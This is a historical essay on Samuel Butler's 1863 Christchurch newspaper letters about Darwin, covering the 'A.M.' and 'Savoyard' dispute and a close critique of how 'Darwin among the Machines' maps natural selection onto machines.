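He finished with a church in a neighbouring province where the barrel organ had to play its jigs and waltzes before it reached the psalm. He thought Darwinism was similar because it always came round to religion in the end. If it weren't for its supposed effect on religion, he said, nobody would waste time reading about polar bears that swim about catching flies until they "get the fins they wish for".

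The article is funny but contains hardly any argument. An idea is not false because somebody had it before, and much of what the writer collected was not the same idea. Pythagoras taught that souls move from one body to another, which does not explain how the bodies came to differ.

Butler believed the writer was Charles John Abraham, the Bishop of Wellington. In 1865 he told Darwin so, qualifying it with "I believe", and asked him not to repeat the name. By 1901, in notes that Jones printed, he was treating it as fact, as did Jones in his biography and as do Numbers and Stenhouse. Streatfeild, introducing the exchange in *Canterbury Pieces*, did not know what authority Butler had, but thought Butler might have had private information from the newspaper. The modern editors of Darwin's letters also consider the attribution uncertain.

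No one has found independent evidence that the bishop wrote the article, so the later, more confident statements probably all go back to Butler. He was well placed to hear who wrote it and may have been right, but it would be a little odd for a bishop on the North Island to write a Christchurch paper's leading article.

### Butler answers as "A.M."

Butler replied on 21 February as "A.M.", pretending to be a third party with complaints about both pieces. He called the Dialogue's author rash, partisan and repetitive, and said that his lights were "not brilliant ones". Butler explained in his letter to Darwin of October 1865 that he had heard two or three people whose opinion he valued criticise the Dialogue severely, and had deferred to their judgement. He also wanted to sound less impassioned, though he was "really exceedingly angry".

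Some of the self-criticism was fair, because F. repeats the same argument and passes over the difficulties. The disguise also let Butler recommend Darwin while appearing to have no stake in the quarrel. In 1901 he remembered the whole episode as "very young and silly".

A.M. then summarized "Barrel-Organs" as a list of absurd deductions. In this summary, Darwin's theory is wrong because Hallam, a historian whom the article quotes, once corrected his own mistake, and also because Bruno was a pantheist.

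A.M.'s own case for Darwin was modest. He pointed out that the zoologist Thomas Henry Huxley had supported the theory before the British Association, the country's main scientific gathering, at Cambridge in 1862. He admitted that Owen had opposed Huxley "tooth and nail", and said he was citing the debate only to show that the theory deserved a respectful hearing. He also cited English magazines in Darwin's support, including *Once a Week*, but Darwin's modern editors have found no review of the book there.

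A.M. concluded that anyone could see the theory was plausible, but only naturalists could decide whether it was true. Everyone else had to "sit on the stairs" until the naturalists came out with an answer. F. had been much bolder when he told C. that C. had no right to reject Darwin's conclusions.

"The Savoyard", who had written "Barrel-Organs", answered A.M. on 14 March. The pseudonym matched the earlier title, since street musicians with barrel organs often came from Savoy. A.M. had challenged him to find anything about natural selection or the struggle for existence in Erasmus Darwin. He produced a note from *The Botanic Garden*, Erasmus Darwin's long poem about plants. In the note, a philosopher suggests that the first insects were parts of flowers that had worked loose, and that some of them then acquired wings, fins or claws through "their ceaseless efforts" to find food and avoid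 injury.

Four days later A.M. conceded that he had been careless and that the note contained the germ of Charles Darwin's theory, though a very crude one. He added that discovering the egg did not discredit the chicken. He also distinguished a speculation from a theory, comparing the speculator to a man who has climbed to a height and seen something in the distance that he cannot quite make out, and the theorist to one who has kept looking until he is sure what it is.

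Butler could have conceded much less. In Erasmus Darwin's note, the insects get their wings through their own efforts, which play no part in natural selection. The note describes one creature changing into another, and its insects do need food and safety, but it doesn't describe selection. Writing as A.M., Butler missed this and gave the weaker reply that Charles Darwin had worked the idea out properly.

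Streatfeild wondered whether this exchange first turned Butler's attention to the older evolutionists. The guess is attractive, but nothing confirms it. Butler later wrote *Evolution, Old and New* to show how much Charles Darwin owed to Erasmus Darwin and others, which was close to what the Savoyard had told him in 1863.

### The bear and the whale

A.M. had also accused the Savoyard of misrepresenting Darwin about the bear. According to A.M., Darwin said only that the explorer Samuel Hearne had seen a black bear in North America swimming for hours with its mouth open, catching insects "almost like a whale". A.M. called it "disgraceful" to turn this into a claim that bears got fins by wanting them. He raised the matter again on 18 March, adding that he had searched his copy repeatedly and found nothing more.

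On 11 April the Savoyard quoted the next sentence from his own copy. In it Darwin sees no difficulty in natural selection making a race of bears more and more aquatic, with larger and larger mouths, until it produced a creature "as monstrous as a whale". The editor of *The Press* checked the third edition, the only one he had, and added a note saying that it agreed with A.M. but that he had heard earlier editions were different. He suspected that Darwin had become ashamed of the sentence and withdrawn it.

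The editor was right that the two men had different editions.

| Edition of the *Origin* | How the bear catches insects | Sentence on bears becoming like whales | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 1859 | "like a whale" | Present | 184 |
| Second, January 1860 | "almost like a whale" | Removed | 184 |
| Third, April 1861 | "almost like a whale" | Removed | 202 |

The Savoyard must have had the first edition of the *Origin*. He put "almost like a whale" in capitals when he quoted A.M.'s version, perhaps because his own copy had no "almost".

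Each man had quoted his own copy honestly, but neither was entirely right about Darwin. Darwin had once imagined a bear's descendants becoming something like a whale, so A.M. was wrong to insist that Darwin had said "this and nothing more". But even in the first edition, the bears do not wish for anything. Bears with slightly larger mouths would catch more insects and leave more cubs, provided that the supply of insects was constant and no better-adapted animal already lived there. The Savoyard had added the wishing himself, which was a large part of A.M.'s complaint.

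A.M. never acknowledged the missing sentence. His last letter was about hybrid ducks. The *Saturday Review* had reported in January that hybrids between distinct species of duck at the London Zoological Gardens had bred for three or four generations. This helped Darwin, because people usually believed that the offspring of two different species could not breed with one another, which made species seem permanently separate. A.M. feared that everyone was by now "dead sick of Darwin", and sent the Savoyard his compliments.

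Butler dated this serious letter about ducks 17 May and signed it A.M., but for unknown reasons *The Press* did not print it until 22 June. Nine days earlier, the paper had printed "Darwin among the Machines", in which Butler, writing as Cellarius, called for the destruction of every machine. The duck letter makes it unlikely that the Cellarius letter was a sign that Butler had tired of Darwin or turned against him. In 1865 he told Darwin that he had "always delighted" in the *Origin*, and in 1872 he assured him that he had never meant to laugh at the theory.

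### Darwin looks for the author

Meanwhile, somebody had sent the Dialogue to Darwin without telling him who wrote it. On 24 March Darwin forwarded it to the editor of a periodical and asked, without much hope, whether there was space to reprint it. His letter *To an editor* praises the Dialogue's "clear & accurate" view of his theory. He also found it remarkable that the piece came from a colony exactly twelve years old, where he would have expected people to think only of material interests. He probably meant Canterbury, where the main body of settlers had landed in December 1850. Scholars have not identified the editor, and no periodical of the time seems to have reprinted the piece.

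Darwin left out the year, but it must have been 1863. The Dialogue appeared in December 1862, Darwin knew the author's name by December 1863, and March 1863 is the only March between those dates. The post was also quick enough, since printed papers that the geologist Julius Haast sent him from Canterbury in November 1862 had reached him by 22 January.

In 1912 Jones bought the letter, with its detached signature, from a London dealer for 27s. 6d. and gave it to Christchurch. His account of the letter in *The Press* prompted a new search of the newspaper's files for the Dialogue. Miss Colborne-Veel, whose father had edited the paper in Butler's time, found it, and *The Press* reprinted it on 8 June 1912.

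In his letter *To Julius von Haast* of 18 July 1863, Darwin made his first guess at the author, wondering whether Haast had written the "very amusing & really excellently done Dialogue". It was a sensible guess. Haast had stayed with Butler at Mesopotamia and was the first president of the Philosophical Institute of Canterbury, a learned society that first met in August 1862. At its inaugural dinner that September, he called the *Origin* "the great work of the age" and compared natural history before Darwin with astronomy before Galileo, Kepler and Newton. In his letter *To Julius von Haast* of 22 January 1863, Darwin told him that he had seldom read anything more spirited.

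Haast wrote to Darwin on 9 December 1862 that he had outlined the purpose of the *Origin* in order to protect the Institute's members and the public from "the prejudices of bigoted people". He had carried the book through the Southern Alps that year and read it in his tent, sometimes so absorbed that only a storm or an avalanche roused him. He had also named a mountain after Darwin. The letter never arrived, and Darwin learned all this only in July, from a copy that Haast enclosed with another letter of 5 March 1863.

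Four months before "Barrel-Organs" appeared, Haast had also told his audience that Darwin's theories were not altogether new, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He credited Darwin with treating the subject philosophically and collecting a mass of facts, and A.M. defended Darwin in March along much the same lines. In a July 1863 letter to Darwin, Haast regretted that he had shortened the address by cutting a passage on the enormous difference between Darwin and his predecessors. So people in Christchurch were discussing Darwin's originality before Butler published anything about him. There is no record here of Butler attending the dinner, but he knew the speaker and spent much of that year in town.

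Darwin also asked Haast to get the Institute's members to record how European weeds and insects were spreading, and which native species were giving way. Butler had published an example, his cats and quail, a month earlier. Haast replied in July with several more. Norwegian rats had destroyed the native rat, houseflies were driving off the native bluebottle, and watercress was choking the river in Christchurch. Hunters had killed 22,000 wild pigs on a single run, at sixpence a tail, without visibly reducing their numbers. Canterbury's readers of Darwin could watch one species displace another around them, and Haast at least was ready to extend the idea to people. He quoted what he described as a Māori saying, that the Māori would disappear before the white man as the native rat had done before the European one, and called it "a very true one".

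The Institute elected Darwin an honorary member on 7 August. Stevens, the Institute's secretary, sent him a printed notice with the word "unanimously" added by hand. Haast told him that the vote included the parsons, so some local clergy were willing to honour Darwin whatever the Savoyard thought of him.

By December 1863 Darwin knew the author's correct name, apparently from Haast. Darwin was ill, so his wife Emma wrote for him to the botanist Joseph Hooker, identifying the author as "a Mr Butler", grandson of Darwin's old headmaster at Shrewsbury. With the letter she sent two "squibs" by Butler, which Haast had reported "made a noise". One was "Darwin among the Machines", which had therefore reached Darwin within six months of publication. A copy is still among Darwin's papers in Cambridge. Emma added that "he" had not thought the squibs fit for publication but the editor had put them in.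 "He" could mean Haast, but Butler makes better sense.

The first known letters between Butler and Darwin date from the autumn of 1865, when Butler sent Darwin his pamphlet on the resurrection. Darwin replied on 30 September that the main argument was quite new to him. Butler wrote again on 1 October and enclosed A.M.'s first letter. Darwin returned it on 6 October and said he had especially enjoyed the part in which Butler criticised himself.

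Darwin did not mention that he had tried to have the Dialogue reprinted. This puzzled Streatfeild, who suspected that some letters were missing. A simpler explanation is that there may have been no need to mention it. Sale remembered that Butler already knew of Darwin's approval, and Butler seems to assume in his letter that Darwin knew the Dialogue.

### What Butler understood by June 1863

By the time he wrote about machines, Butler understood natural selection well enough to explain it with his own examples, and Darwin thought the explanation accurate. Butler also knew that, under the theory, animals do not grow new parts by wishing for them, and he had lost his temper over the example of a bear that grew fins this way. He was much weaker on the evidence. In these pieces he says almost nothing about embryos, rudimentary organs or the geographical distribution of species, although Darwin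 devoted a good part of the *Origin* to them. He also missed the best answer available to him when the Savoyard brought up the older evolutionists.

Butler also liked to describe selection as improvement. F. says that famine will gradually improve the cats, as a farmer's culling improves a flock. Unlike a farmer, famine has no aim, and the cats that survive are the ones best able to live through a food shortage. F. seems to know this, because he also says that the survivors are those best fitted to the conditions around them. But Butler used "culled" for both processes, which made it easy to pass from one to the other without noticing. If he confused the two in the letter on machines, ignorance of Darwin is therefore a poor explanation.

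## How the letter applies Darwin's theory to machines

In "Darwin among the Machines", Butler at first keeps natural selection separate from selection by humans. He writes that "subservience to the use of man" has played the part among machines that natural selection has played among plants and animals. This substitution lets him go through the *Origin* more or less topic by topic and put a machine wherever Darwin has a plant or an animal.

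The table follows the order of the letter and sets each step beside the passage of the *Origin* that it most resembles.

| Butler's step | Nearest passage in the *Origin* | What Butler changed |
|---|---|---|
| Five simple machines, then the lever alone | Four or five ancestors for all animals, then one for all life | Left out Darwin's warning about analogy |
| A mechanical kingdom after mineral, vegetable and animal | Animals and plants both develop from some low form between the two | Turned a fork into a ladder |
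| Genera, species and varieties of machine | Classification as a family tree | Proposed the work and left it to others |
| "Subservience to the use of man" | Domestic breeds adapted to "man's use or fancy" | Put it in the place of natural selection |
| The knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe | Useless organs compared to silent letters | Took his example from a manufactured object |
| Small watches descended from large clocks | Giant fossil sloths and their small living relatives | Made the small form a descendant of the large one |

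### The lever as common ancestor

Butler opens by congratulating his generation on its machinery and then asks where this progress is leading. To show how far it has gone, he returns to "the earliest primordial types of mechanical life", the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley. These are called simple machines because each changes the size or direction of a force without a complicated mechanism. Butler reduces the five to one, the lever, and compares it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*.

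Butler introduces the reduction to a single ancestor with a parenthesis, "for analogy would lead us one step further". Darwin uses almost the same words near the end of the *Origin*, where analogy would lead him "one step farther", from a few original ancestors to one. Butler changed "me" to "us" but kept the phrase and the order of the argument, from about five ancestors to one. He must have meant his readers to recognise Darwin's passage.

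The first two editions of the *Origin* have "further" and the later ones have "farther", according to Darwin Online, which compares all six line by line. Butler's letter has "further", although he was using the third edition in February 1863. This is poor evidence that he had an earlier copy. Either Butler or a compositor could easily have swapped one spelling for the other, and the text of the letter comes from the 1914 reprint, which also misprints "cirripedes" as "cinipedes".

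Other words in Butler's sentence fit the third edition rather well. Darwin revised the book heavily for that edition, adding 266 sentences and altering 617, by Chancellor's count in *Darwin's Origin of species, third edition (1861)*. In the 1861 text on Darwin Online, the paragraph on the single ancestor compares the animal and vegetable "kingdoms" and suggests that both "may have been developed" from one low form. Butler writes of "one primordial type from which all the mechanical kingdom has been developed". "Primordial" is in every edition, and "kingdom" and "developed" were common words, so the similarity adds only a little to the evidence from the page numbers Butler had cited in February.

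*The Press* had printed Darwin's sentence three months earlier, on 14 March, in the letter where the Savoyard brought up Erasmus Darwin's insects. The Savoyard shortened it to "Analogy would lead me to the belief", leaving out the words about a step. Butler includes those words, so he either copied them from the *Origin* or remembered them from reading it.

Butler did not borrow the next sentence, in which Darwin warns that "analogy may be a deceitful guide". In the third edition, Darwin also says that the inference that all life has a single ancestor rests chiefly on analogy, and that it does not matter whether anyone accepts it. He was much surer that all vertebrates had a common ancestor, because he could point to their similar structures and embryos.

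Butler offers no comparable evidence that other machines descended from the lever. A pulley works on the same principle as a lever, and a screw is an inclined plane wound round a cylinder, but these similarities do not show that anybody made the first pulley by altering a lever. Darwin was careful to distinguish similarity from descent when he classified whales. Butler's lever comes first as it would in a textbook, because it is the easiest device to explain.

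Butler's list also omits the wheel and axle, which textbooks usually included and every clock needs. He may have left it out to have five types, matching Darwin's "four or five", or he may have forgotten it.

### A kingdom of machines

Butler says he chose the phrase "the mechanical kingdom" deliberately, because he sees machines as the next kingdom in a sequence. The vegetable kingdom slowly developed from the mineral, the animal kingdom followed the vegetable, and a new kingdom has sprung up "in these last few ages". He describes the machines of 1863 as only its "antediluvian prototypes", or forms from before the Flood.

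Darwin suggested that animals and plants might both have branched from something like the low organisms that naturalists disagreed over how to classify. He cited the American botanist Asa Gray, who thought that the spores of some algae lived first like animals and then unmistakably like plants. Unlike Butler, Darwin did not derive animals from plants, and his argument in that passage does not involve minerals.

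Butler had already mocked the ladder version in the Dialogue, where F. calls C.'s line of descent from duckweed nonsensical, so he very probably knew he was simplifying. He could use the old ladder of kingdoms because it seems to have a next rung, whereas a branching tree gives no particular reason to expect machines after animals.

The ladder also hides a gap in the line of descent. Under Darwin's theory a new group always branches from an older one, but the first lever did not descend from an animal. Somebody picked it up or made it. Darwin did not explain the first living thing either. In this paragraph of the second edition he wrote that the Creator had breathed life into it, and in the third he removed the words. Once life exists, though, his theory does not require a maker, while Butler's account requires one for the lever and every machine that came after it.

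### Classifying machines

Butler next regrets that he knows too little about natural history and machinery to classify machines "into the genera and sub-genera, species, varieties and sub-varieties". He leaves that task, and tracing the links between machines of very different kinds, to someone with more education and talent. He is parodying a scientist's modesty, but he is also following Darwin, who expected his theory to make classification easier.

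Darwin thought that naturalists would stop worrying about whether a form was "in essence a species", as they had when arguing over whether some fifty British brambles were true species. They would only have to decide whether a form was constant enough, and different enough from other forms, to deserve a name. This approach would suit machines, which have no hidden essence to argue about. An engineer can tell a paddle steamer from a screw steamer and decide without any theory whether the difference deserves a name.

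Arranging machines in a family tree would be harder. The branches of a tree must stay apart once they have separated, as animal lineages mostly do. A breeder cannot give sheep a pigeon's wings, but engineers routinely combine features from distant lines. They put steam engines on wheels to make locomotives, and also put them in ships. The *Great Eastern*, which had three means of propulsion, could be traced to at least three sorts of vessel. A chart of its ancestry would look more like a net than a tree. It would still record real history, since people did copy these things from earlier machines, but it would lack the nested groups from which Darwin inferred a single ancestor.

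### Human use in the place of natural selection

Darwin opened the *Origin* with selection by people, which he called artificial selection. He found it striking that domestic breeds are adapted "to man's use or fancy" and not to their own good. As examples, he compares the dray-horse with the race-horse, and sheep bred for cultivated land with those bred for mountain pasture. Butler's phrase "subservience to the use of man" is very close in meaning to Darwin's, and he probably had the passage in mind.

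Two of Darwin's examples in the same passage are living things that people used much like machines. One is the fuller's teazle, a plant whose hooked heads workers used to raise the surface of woollen cloth. Darwin says no mechanical contrivance can rival its hooks. The other is the turnspit dog, a small dog that ran inside a wheel to turn the meat in front of a kitchen fire. Cooks could also turn the spit with a clockwork or smoke-driven jack, and they judged dog and machine on much the same grounds. Butler therefore had to extend Darwin's ideas only a little to treat a useful machine as a kind of livestock.

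But Butler did have to move it to another part of the theory. Darwin writes that people select only for their own good, and nature only for the good of the creature she tends. He also held that natural selection could not modify one species exclusively for the good of another, a rule that appears in the second and fourth editions on Darwin Online. Machines routinely break this rule. The hands of a watch help the person who reads them, and they benefit the watch only because people are more likely to mend and copy a watch they can read. A merino benefits from its fleece in much the same indirect way, because the farmer who wants the wool feeds the sheep and breeds from it.

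### The tobacco pipe

Rudimentary organs were harder to find in machines. Butler writes that "some few machines" have such organs, "feebly developed and perfectly useless", which point to an ancestor that has since died out or changed. He says in a footnote that "a learned brother philosopher" read the manuscript and asked him for an example. Butler does not name this friend, who may be real or part of the joke.

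Butler's example of a part that has lost its use is the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. He says that very early pipes had a broad, flat foot there, so that a smoker could rest the bowl on a table without the heat marking it. The rim under a teacup does the same job. The foot then shrank until it was too small to stand on. Butler gives no dates and describes no particular pipes, but his method is sound. He compares an older form, in which the part has a clear use, with a later form that keeps only a remnant of it. Darwin argued in the same way from closely similar beetles of the same genus, or even the same species, some of which have full-sized wings and others only the beginnings of wings.

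Even Darwin's comparison with silent letters, which Darwin Online gives from his chapter on classification, uses something that people made. Writers kept a letter in the spelling of a word after speakers had stopped pronouncing it. A pipe-maker who leaves a useless knob on the bowl does much the same thing, so Butler had a precedent in the *Origin* for looking at human products this way.

Butler's explanation of how the foot shrank is less convincing. "Use and disuse have here come into play", he writes, but a pipe cannot shrink from disuse as Darwin thought a duck's wing could. If a smoker never rests his pipe on the table, its foot stays the same size, and so does the foot of the next pipe from the same mould. The foot gets smaller only if pipe-makers alter their moulds, perhaps because customers no longer care about it or because a smaller foot takes less clay. Another of Darwin's principles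 fits this better. He held that animals tend to save the material in useless structures, and that this economy often helped to get rid of rudimentary parts altogether.

In the footnote, Butler also says that rudimentary organs are rarer in machines than in animals because of "the more prompt action of the human selection" compared with natural selection, which is slower but "even surer". He adds that people make mistakes but that in the long run nature never does.

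Darwin drew a similar contrast. He thought that human breeders' products were bound to be poor beside nature's, because breeders had so little time and nature had whole geological periods. But he did not think that breeders were especially strict. He notes that they often start from an eye-catching oddity, protect their animals through bad seasons, and do not rigidly destroy the inferior ones. Makers and customers can be just as lenient with a harmless knob. Butler does not count the useless parts in machines, so they may not be rare. He admits that the pipe is "an imperfect example", and it has no moving parts and is hardly a machine.

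### The watch

Butler says that some of the lowest vertebrates grew far larger than their more highly organised living relatives, and that machines have likewise often become smaller as they developed. His main example is the watch. He asks the reader to examine "the beautiful structure of the little animal" and "the intelligent play of the minute members which compose it". The watch, he says, developed from "the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century" and is no worse for being smaller.

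Nothing in the *Origin* closely matches Butler's example of the watch. The nearest thing is Darwin's discussion of South America, which has both fossils of giant sloths and small living sloths. Darwin flatly denied that the living animals were shrunken descendants of the giants. He thought the giants had died out without descendants, and that some smaller fossil species might be the real ancestors. Butler's watch, by contrast, descends from the big clock, but the small form is not degenerate in either case.

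The letter also contains a counterexample to the trend toward smaller machines. Butler begins with the *Great Eastern*, an enormous ship that he presents as the height of mechanical development. He says only that machines "often" shrink, and he admits that clocks in his own day were not getting smaller. Brunel needed room for coal, while the owner of a watch wanted to put it in his pocket. Whether a machine grew or shrank depended on its use, as one would expect if people select machines for their usefulness.

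Butler then predicts that watches may replace clocks entirely. Clocks would become extinct "like the earlier saurians", the great fossil reptiles, and the watch would be the only survivor of its race. Darwin's theory gives some reason to doubt this. Darwin argued that related forms tend to diverge because those that live in different ways compete less. A tower clock tells the time to a whole street and a watch goes wherever its owner does, so both could go on finding buyers.

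The watch was also a pointed choice because many readers would have known William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802), though Butler does not mention him. Paley, an English clergyman, began his argument for God with a watch found on a heath. He reasoned that its parts fit together for a purpose, so it must have had a maker, and he argued the same about animals. Butler reverses Paley's comparison by calling a watch an animal. But watches do have makers, whatever one believes about animals, and Butler's analogy has to allow for them.

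### Variation, inheritance and reproduction in clocks

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that they inherit traits, and that helpful variations tend to lead to more offspring. A clock has no offspring in the ordinary sense, but clockmakers build new clocks on the pattern of old ones. The design therefore multiplies, and a clock descends from the earlier clock its maker copied.

Clocks show the kind of variation Darwin's theory requires. Early mechanical clocks ran on falling weights, so they had to stand upright in one place. Later makers drove the wheels with a coiled spring, which made clocks portable. Darwin allowed that a useful change in a domestic breed might come in a single step, as he thought had probably happened with the turnspit dog, so this change is not too large to count as variation.

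The cause of variation is harder to fit to Darwin's theory. Wolf cubs are born slim or heavy regardless of how fast the deer are, and hunting then affects which ones survive. A clockmaker who tries a spring, however, is usually trying to make a portable clock. He may fail, and a badly cut wheel is as accidental as any variation in a litter, but many of his attempts are aimed at something useful from the start. Inventors therefore do not have to wait for a helpful accident, which is one reason machines could advance with the "gigantic strides" that Butler contrasts with the slow progress of plants and animals.

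Clockmakers pass on their designs in the workshop. An apprentice learns his master's methods, inherits his tools and takes old watches apart to see how they work. His copies are faithful enough for improvements to build up over generations of makers. He can also borrow one part from a watch and another from a clock, which is why the family tree turns into a net. If a repairer fits a better part to an old watch, the next maker can copy it, so characteristics that a watch acquires during its working life can reach later watches. Darwin's mistaken belief about the ducks' wing bones is therefore a fair description of inheritance in the workshop.

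The Italian historian of medicine Gilberto Corbellini (2026) argues in *Darwin e le macchine* that Darwin's theory would make no sense without a hereditary programme written in the genome, and that Butler could not have known this. Darwin did not know it either. He had no correct account of how inheritance worked and relied on the fact that the young resemble their parents. Genes explain how living things copy themselves so accurately, but selection requires only enough accuracy for small advantages to accumulate. Clockmakers achieved that by working from patterns and training apprentices.

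The last requirement is differential reproduction, which means that some designs leave more copies than others. In clockmaking this depends on customers. If small timepieces sell quickly, their makers produce more of them and other makers copy them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten of every hundred new timepieces are watches and the rest are clocks, and that the ratio of watches to clocks rises by a fifth every year because people like carrying watches. After twelve years, makers would produce about as many watches as clocks. After twenty-four, they would produce nearly nine watches for every clock.

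Even so, old designs can stay in use for a long time. A parish may go on repairing its church clock long after a better one is available, as a farmer may keep a favourite old dog. Such habits slow the change but don't prevent it.

Clocks therefore pass all three tests, provided that "reproduction" means people copying a design. This is a major qualification, because people introduce most of the variations on purpose and pass them on by teaching, and buyers decide which ones spread.

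### Where the standard of success comes from

This is artificial selection, and Butler knew it. He contrasts "human selection" with natural selection in the footnote, and in the main text he says that human use has taken natural selection's place. But he then moves on from the watch to predict that machines will be humanity's successors, and human selection does not obviously lead to that outcome.

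Breeding merinos for wool gives farmers sheep with more wool but does not make the sheep better at managing without farmers. By the same reasoning, centuries of selection for usefulness should give people more useful machines. This process does not favour machines that serve themselves, because people would stop making any machine that stopped being useful.

Butler could reply that people also select machines for being self-acting. Factory owners prefer an engine that controls its own speed because it saves an attendant's wages, so machines come to need less and less watching. This is true, and it makes his argument stronger than a comparison with sheep would suggest. But the engine's governor keeps it at the speed an engineer has chosen, so the machine still serves a human purpose even when no one is operating it.

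Corbellini makes the general objection that Butler was wrong about evolution because the criterion of value in artificial systems comes from outside them. A slow wolf goes hungry, which is bad for the wolf itself, but a slow watch is bad only because somebody wants to know the time. Most of this point is already in Darwin's line about man selecting for his own good, which Corbellini uses against Butler.

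Corbellini also argues that machines look like agents because people evolved to interpret the behaviour of those they live among, and so readily see intentions in anything that appears to pursue a goal. Butler's prose makes full use of this tendency. Once he has called the watch a "little animal" and its movement "intelligent", it sounds natural to ask what will become of its species. Corbellini thinks the same habit of mind still affects discussion of artificial intelligence. In his view, each generation has restated Butler's worry in its own technical language, most recently as "recursive self-improvement" and "misalignment", but the underlying moral and psychological ideas have changed much less.

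The first chapter of the *Origin* contains a good answer to the objection about value, though Butler did not use it in the letter. Darwin distinguishes between methodical selection, in which a breeder sets out to make a new breed, and what he calls unconscious selection. A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from the best of them, but he has "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". If many owners do this for centuries, they alter it anyway. Darwin considered unconscious selection more important for his purpose than methodical selection. He was slightly more cautious about it in the edition Butler used, replacing "I cannot doubt" with "we may infer", as Darwin Online records.

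Darwin's best example of unintended change through breeding would have appealed to a runholder. Two English breeders, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock of Leicester sheep bred purely from Robert Bakewell's stock for more than fifty years. Darwin cites the livestock writer William Youatt, who reported that the two flocks had become so different that they looked like separate varieties. Each breeder had only kept choosing the sheep he thought best, and neither had wanted or could have expected this result.

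People who bought watches were practising what Darwin called unconscious selection. Each wanted a watch that would fit in a pocket and keep fair time, and probably none wanted to change the history of clockmaking. In an invented example, clocks fall from ninety per cent of production to about ten within twenty-five years, although no customer has anything against clocks. Darwin adds that once people agree on the valuable points of a breed, unconscious selection tends to keep exaggerating them. If buyers agree that a good watch is thin, makers will keep trying to make watches thinner, without anyone having to decide how thin they should end up.

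Corbellini is right that the standard comes from outside the machine, even when selection is unconscious. But people can then supply the standard without anyone controlling the long-run result. Butler could therefore give up the claim that machines develop for their own sake and still maintain that their development may lead to a result nobody chose.

This conclusion is weaker than Butler needs. The two flocks came to differ, but both remained useful sheep. When users do the selecting, the outcome may surprise them, but at each step somebody has to prefer the new version to the old. Butler would have to explain how a series of choices that people liked could leave them worse off.

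Customers choose which machines to buy, but earlier machines can narrow their choice. A person may buy a watch because it is convenient, but once nearly everyone has one, employers and friends start to expect punctuality to the minute, and people who would rather live without a watch have to buy one too. New machines may also have to work with existing ones. A new railway carriage has to fit the existing track, and a telegraph instrument is useless unless it works with the one at the other end of the wire.

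Butler came closer to this argument nine years later, in *Erewhon*. In their history of the idea of evolving machines, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) quote a passage from the book in which the machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". People in that passage keep improving machines because they believe it is in their interest, and they may be wrong. In the 1863 letter, Butler writes only of "subservience to the use of man" and does not ask whether people judge their own interests well.

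Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, imagined a machine to which the objection would not apply. He described it in *Ye Machine*, a paper he wrote around 1867 for a debating society in Cambridge. According to Taylor and Dorin, the machine would have wheels and bands for a brain, could learn from experience and might make others like itself. The copies would vary slightly by accident. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and have the best chance of staying active longer. Marshall concluded that natural selection would then be "in full operation".

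In Marshall's case, the machine succeeds if it keeps itself fuelled and makes copies, whether or not a customer finds it useful. Butler's first examples could do neither. A watch, for instance, needed people to wind it and to make the next one.

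## The forecast of human servitude and the call to destroy machines

After discussing the history of machines, ending with clocks and watches, Butler turns to the future of people. He writes that he has often heard people debate what creature would follow humanity "in the supremacy of the earth", and he answers that humans are building that successor themselves.

Butler predicts that machines will surpass people in strength and self-control, and will treat people well because they need them. He thinks this change has already begun, since more people work with machinery every day, so he calls for war against the machines. If anyone objects that humanity can't destroy its machines, he takes the objection as proof that the machines have already won.

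### Self-acting power in place of intellect

Butler writes that the "self-regulating, self-acting power" of machines "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". Intellect allowed humans, who are rather weak and slow, to control horses and bulls that could have trampled them. Butler expects self-acting power to do as much for machines, though he does not say at this point that they will think.

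This wording lets Butler avoid the obvious objection that the governor of a steam engine has no thoughts. But self-acting power would then have to do everything that intellect did, and a governor only holds a speed that an engineer chose. The people who first tamed horses had to notice that a horse could carry a load, decide to make one do so, catch it, and teach their children to do the same, whereas no machine of 1863 noticed or decided anything in this way.

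Butler could reply that later machines would have aims, since he is writing about "the course of ages". But the trend he describes is towards machines that need less watching, and a machine that needed none could still lack aims. A few lines later he refers to "their minds" as though he had already explained how machines would acquire them.

Butler also leaves out how human power grew as machines improved. He compares the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of plants and animals, but the people who went from the lever to the *Great Eastern* became able to send thousands of passengers across an ocean in a single ship that they owned. Rapid progress is a good reason to expect stronger machines, but Butler needs a further reason to think that they will stop working for their owners.

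### Machines without passions

According to Butler, people will be inferior to machines in power and also in "that moral quality of self-control". He uses "self-control" in two senses. An engine with a governor controls itself by keeping its speed steady, whereas a person shows self-control by feeling angry or greedy and not acting on it. The engine has nothing to resist, so it deserves no credit for its steadiness.

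Butler then lists what machines will escape, beginning with vices such as jealousy and avarice and moving on to misfortunes that other people cause. Two of these, "the insolence of office" and the "spurns" that deserving people take from the unworthy, come from Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. Hamlet gives them as reasons why anybody might prefer to be dead, so Butler's machines avoid the troubles of life much as the dead do.

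The novelist George Eliot imagined a similar future sixteen years later and found it bleak. Taylor and Dorin quote the passage in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines. Eliot's narrator pictures a planet where machines have replaced people and perform operations as intricate as human language, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Butler never says whether his machines feel anything. If they don't, "contentment" is the wrong word for their state, and people would have little reason to look up to them.

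The machines' calm also makes their rule over people harder to explain. Butler gives them "a spirit that knows no wants", and soon afterwards says that if they want "feeding", slaves will see that they "want for nothing". The pun on "want" hides a difficulty. Machines without desires could be supreme in one sense, if people spent their lives looking after them, as worker bees feed a queen who gives no orders. But Butler also promises "beneficent rule" and kind treatment, and kindness needs a motive. He has removed greed and envy from the machines without giving them pity or affection, so he relies on the only motive left, which is that they need people for something.

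Butler tries to strengthen his comparison of machines with living things by pointing to ordinary speech. He says that people who talk of "feeding" a machine show that they recognise it as an organism. But people also talk of feeding a fire, which is not an organism. His argument is slightly stronger when he asks what machine "dies entirely in every part" at the same moment. A mechanic can take sound wheels from a broken engine and fit them to another, but a Victorian surgeon could not do the same with the parts of a dead horse.

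### Horses, dogs and roast mutton

Butler's best-known prediction is that people will become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He adds that people will survive and even improve, and will probably be "better off" domesticated than in their "present wild state".

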